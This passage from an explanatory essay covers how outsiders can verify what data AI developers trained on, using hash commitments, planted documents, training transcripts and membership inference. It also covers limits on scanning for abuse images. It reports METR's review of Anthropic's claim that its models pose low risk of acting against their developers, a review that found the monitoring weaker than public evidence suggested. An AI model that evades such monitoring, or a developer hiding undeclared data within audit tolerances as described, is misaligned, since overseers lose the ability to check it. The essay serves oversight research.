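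| A company's risk report | Anyone, though the company may withhold parts | Whatever the company decides to include |
| An outside review | The reviewer sees more than the public | Whatever the company and the reviewer agree to cover |

Developers can be surprisingly frank in risk reports. Anthropic disclosed in one that its biology classifiers had been off for contractors. But an outside reader cannot tell what a report leaves out.

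METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tried to narrow that gap in its October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

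Some of METR's evidence came from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the private access was useful. But the public has to trust METR's account of the examples, much as it has to trust the FISC's account of redacted material. Unlike the court, which can compel the government to answer, METR needs the company's cooperation. The review also did not concern training data, which would need a different sort of evidence.

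### Did the developer use the filter it described?

Suppose a developer states that it removed laboratory methods for altering viruses, and gives an auditor the filtering software, the raw crawl and the cleaned corpus. The auditor can run the software on a random sample of the raw pages and check whether its decisions match the cleaned corpus. This takes little computing, and it would also show how much harmless medical text the filter removed.

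The developer could still show the auditor one corpus and train on another. To make that harder, it can commit to a corpus by giving the auditor a short code before training. Software produces the code by hashing every document, then combining the hashes in pairs and hashing each pair, until only one hash is left. Changing one word in one document would change the code, so the auditor can later pick documents at random and check that they belong to the committed corpus. The code alone reveals nothing useful about the contents, which should reduce worries about trade secrets.

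An auditor can also test the filter with planted documents. They could add a few hundred papers on altering viruses to the raw crawl, under addresses the developer does not know about, and count how many reach the cleaned corpus.

It is much harder to prove that a particular corpus produced a particular set of weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to do it in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, which contains the data in order, the code, the random numbers used and a series of checkpoints. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the data listed in the transcript, and compares the result with the later one. The two won't match exactly, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order and rounding differences build up. The auditor therefore has to allow some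 difference, and a dishonest developer might be able to hide a small change within it.

An auditor can also run a test that takes less computation. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If the transcript lists a batch as used between two checkpoints, the model's loss on that batch should fall more than its loss on similar text it has not seen. If it does not, the developer probably did not use the batch. This works well for catching a developer who lists data it never used. But someone worried about virology wants to catch a developer who used data it did not list, and for that the auditor has to repeat some of the training.

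Random checks would be much more likely to catch large deceptions than small ones. Suppose a training run were divided into 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeated 50 of them, chosen at random. If 100 stretches contained undeclared text, the auditor would almost certainly pick at least one. If only one did, the chance would be 5%. Repeating 50 stretches would also take 5% of the original computing, which is a lot for a model that trained for months on tens of thousands of chips. The auditor would probably have to borrow the developer's own chips, and would then need some reason to trust them.

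In principle, a developer could use a cryptographic method called a "zero-knowledge proof" to show an auditor that it carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the data that went into it. Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a proof for training in 2024. Proving a single training step took about 15 minutes for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Leading language models are many thousands of times larger and train for a very large number of steps, so the method would have to become far more efficient to cover one of their training runs.

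All of these methods require the developer's help. An outsider who can only use the finished model can try "membership inference", which means checking whether the model predicts a passage suspiciously well. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues found that the methods they tested barely beat random guessing in most cases, partly because a single document usually has little effect on the model. GEMA could show that Suno had trained on its songs because the model reproduced the melodies. The patient could rarely show the same for a single scan, and nobody could use such tests to prove that a virology paper was absent from the training data.

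Verification works only if the developer commits to its data before training starts and keeps the checkpoints and the raw crawl. To limit the loss of privacy from keeping the crawl, the developer could give auditors access for a fixed period after training and then erase the personal data.

### Images that an auditor may not possess

An auditor can check a virology filter by reading a sample of what it missed, but doing the same with child sexual abuse images might be a crime, because American law has no general exception for safety research. Online companies must report the abuse images they know about, but the law does not require them to search for any. A developer therefore has nothing to report if it never checks its corpus, and takes on legal risk and a good deal of work if it checks carefully.

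Thiel's audit of LAION-5B avoided this problem by using hashes and outside organisations that may lawfully handle the images. That is sensible for known images in a dataset, but it does not help anyone test whether a model can generate new ones, because a successful test would create an illegal image.

In November 2025 the British government went further, proposing an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, supported the change. It had recorded 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024. The proposal mainly concerned what models can produce, so it would not by itself settle who may search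 a training corpus.

In the United States, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act in 2025. The bill would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance on screening training data for abuse images, and would give developers that follow it some protection from liability. That protection would remove one reason developers have not to look for these images. But each developer would still decide whether to take part, and those most likely to do so are probably the ones that already scan their data, as Amazon does.

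The auditor may not need to see the images. A developer could check its corpus against an official list of hashes while an auditor watched the software and received only the number of matches. To test the scan, the auditor could plant a few harmless pictures in the corpus and add their hashes to the list.
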